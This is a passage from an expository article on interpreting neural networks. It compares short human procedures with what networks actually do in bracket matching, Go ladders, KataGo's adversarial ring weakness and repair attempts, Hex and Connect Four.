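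The networks seemed to use a procedure similar to one that people had written for this task. The first layer computes the nesting depth of each position, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before they try to read a procedure from them. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications of the second layer's attention:

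- keep only the few directions in which the numbers that control attention vary most, measured on 1,000 training strings
- sort those numbers into clusters and replace each with the centre of its cluster
- put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket.

They then ran the simplified networks and counted how often their predictions matched the original's. When they kept only four directions, the predictions matched nearly 100% of the time on strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training. The match was considerably worse on new structures, because the simplified networks made mistakes where the original network still answered almost perfectly.

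The third simplification matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the first two simplifications keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. The coarse features may be enough for familiar strings. A version with eight directions failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

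They found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions matched the networks better on Java than on three other programming languages. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head cut the match on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. But there was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, so new kinds of input don't always make the match worse.

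These networks were small, and each test simplified only one part. A short written procedure replaces the whole network, so it has more ways to go wrong. Fitting the simplification to unusual inputs as well might narrow the gap, but a researcher would have to know which ones to include.

### Ladders in Go

People use a short procedure to solve a well-known problem in Go called the ladder. Players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a connected group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty, and the defender keeps extending it to get a second. The stones form a staircase across the board until the group reaches the edge and the attacker captures it.

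The group can escape if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is in the way. A person can therefore follow the diagonal to the edge and start the ladder only if they find no breaker.

The Leela Zero study mentioned earlier examined how the network, which has 40 blocks of layers, takes the breaker into account. On 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The study then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the boards without one.

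Copying just one of the network's 256 channels, number 118, in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the change in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information can travel only two points per block in each direction, and on the example board channel 118 responded to the breaker about as early as this limit allows.

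Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When the experimenters moved a stone to remove the ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely while the channel stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network must recognize the ladder, but the experimenters did not find it.

How the channel detects the breaker is also mostly unexplained. The experimenters identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help form the signal, but together these recovered only about 40% of its effect. They studied ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions. The network has separate mechanisms for the others, although these seem to include similar signals.

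The human rule, "follow the diagonal", works for a ladder of any length, but Leela Zero was much less accurate when the ladder on the starting board was shorter or longer than the two lengths in the main experiment. The rule therefore describes the network fairly well at those two lengths and poorly at others. Players rarely play ladders out, so long ones were probably rare in training.

### Groups that form a ring

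A more serious misjudgement affects some of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a ring.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
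|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The opponent loses to human amateurs, so it isn't beating KataGo through general skill. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of these games, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. More search helps KataGo, but ten million simulations can take over an hour per move.

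Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring in one of them. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. A version of KataGo with extra training on ring positions differed from the original in much the same way. These channels are a good place to look for the misjudgement, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause it. A researcher could test whether they do by patching their activations from the broken-ring position into the complete-ring position and checking whether KataGo becomes less confident.

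A group of Go stones is safe from capture if it has two separate eyes, which are empty points that the group surrounds. An expert player who tested four independently trained programs has suggested that the network may count a group's eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, a count could travel all the way round and be added again, so that a group with less than two eyes looks permanently safe.

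If this is right, the network follows a short procedure with an error in it. The faulty count would match a correct one for every group that doesn't form a ring, so ordinary games wouldn't reveal the error. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether KataGo is overconfident about a ring that has part of an eye, but not about a ring that has nothing to count twice.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the opponent's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. People have since used it against several other top programs, which make the same misjudgement.

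### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used just 32 simulations per move. However, opponents with further training found other rings that worked. In the table, the results for the first two networks come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

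| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with positions from newer opponents added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The differences between rows don't reflect progress alone, because the amount of search and the training of the opponents also varied. For the last row, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an opponent to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat the opponent. The final network usually beat all the earlier opponents. But an opponent that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against that network at 512 simulations, with less than 5% as much training.

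The successful rings differ in size, location and especially the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and no harder to handle, but the network's learned defences don't carry over smoothly from one ring to another.

This makes the repaired networks harder to describe than the original. A procedure for the original KataGo could include the exception "treat a large ring as safe". For a repaired network, that exception would predict blunders on rings the network now handles correctly, and a correct rule for judging groups would miss the blunders that remain. The exception would need to specify which rings the network still misjudges, and nobody has found a short way to do that.

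Tseng and colleagues also trained a transformer to play Go at a professional level. A transformer can relate distant points directly, while KataGo's usual design combines information from neighbouring points. Ring attacks beat the transformer too, so the usual design isn't the sole cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play training, in which a program may never meet an opponent that exposes the error.

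KataGo has another weakness that doesn't involve rings. It gives away two stones unnecessarily, a rule against repeating positions stops it from capturing one in return, and a dead group of the opponent's comes back to life. The opponent won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. The network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids, so the mistake is probably a failure to anticipate how the rule will affect the group a few moves later.

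In the January 2025 version of the study, newly trained opponents overcame all three defences. The study doesn't establish whether KataGo's 2026 networks are still vulnerable. Wins against the old opponents wouldn't show that they are safe, since earlier networks also beat the opponents they had trained against.

### Longer routes to a won game in Hex

A procedure can also fail to predict moves that aren't mistakes. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested an AlphaZero agent, which combines a network with tree search, on a 9-by-9 board.

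One of the patterns the researchers tested is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. For each pattern, the researchers built 100 positions in which the agent had to use the pattern correctly or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the patterns that help a player connect.

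The agent played less efficiently when it had a choice. In one position where it was certain to win, six moves would have brought the end closer, but it sometimes played a seventh that achieved almost nothing. In 49 of 100 continuations from that position, it took more moves than necessary. In 25% of another set of tests, it filled cells that couldn't affect the result.

This happens because the training objective counts a win as +1 however long it takes, so the agent gets no extra reward for winning quickly. In the position with six useful moves, nearly every available move had an estimated value above 0.98, so the estimates gave the search little basis for choosing among them.

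The procedure "Complete the connection as soon as possible" mispredicts many of these moves, although it is sensible advice. The agent's moves still preserve the win, so the error is entirely in the procedure. A better procedure would assign similar probabilities to all moves that keep the win safe. It wouldn't predict the exact move, but it would accurately reflect how little the agent distinguishes between them.

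Lovering and colleagues designed their tests to include a threat of losing. When they removed the threat, the agent passed the tests less often because it took longer routes. A researcher who used only the tests without the threat might conclude that the agent didn't understand the patterns.

### Connect Four against perfect play

Kong and colleagues used an exact solver to check the moves in 60 Connect Four games that AlphaZero agents from three training runs played against themselves. The agents chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but they missed at least once in every game. The first miss usually came within the first two moves.

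On 56 positions reached by random moves, the match fell to 58.9%. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that "play perfectly" describes the agents less well outside the positions they normally reach.

The solver's score also depends on speed. It prefers faster wins and slower losses, so a move can count as a miss without changing who wins. One of the published games contains misses of both kinds:

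| Move in the game | Solver's judgement | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| First player's opening move | turns a win into a loss | changes it |
| First player's second move | loses sooner than necessary | none |
| Second player's fifth move | turns a win into a draw | changes it |

Misses that change the result are playing errors. Those that only lead to a slower win or a quicker loss may occur because the agent ignores speed, as in Hex. Both kinds count against the explanation that the agent plays the solver's best move, but only the first counts against the weaker explanation that it keeps the best result available.

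The 78.5% also overstates how well perfect play predicts the agent's exact choices, because in some positions the solver rates five moves as equally good and any of them counts as a match. A procedure that had to name one move would match the agent less often.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training signal, which raised the agent's agreement with the solver to 84.9% in full games and 76.8% on the random positions. Perfect play described the agent better because the added training had changed the agent. To explain the original agent, a researcher could sort its 465 misses by whether they changed the result, then look for a short rule that predicts when each kind occurs.
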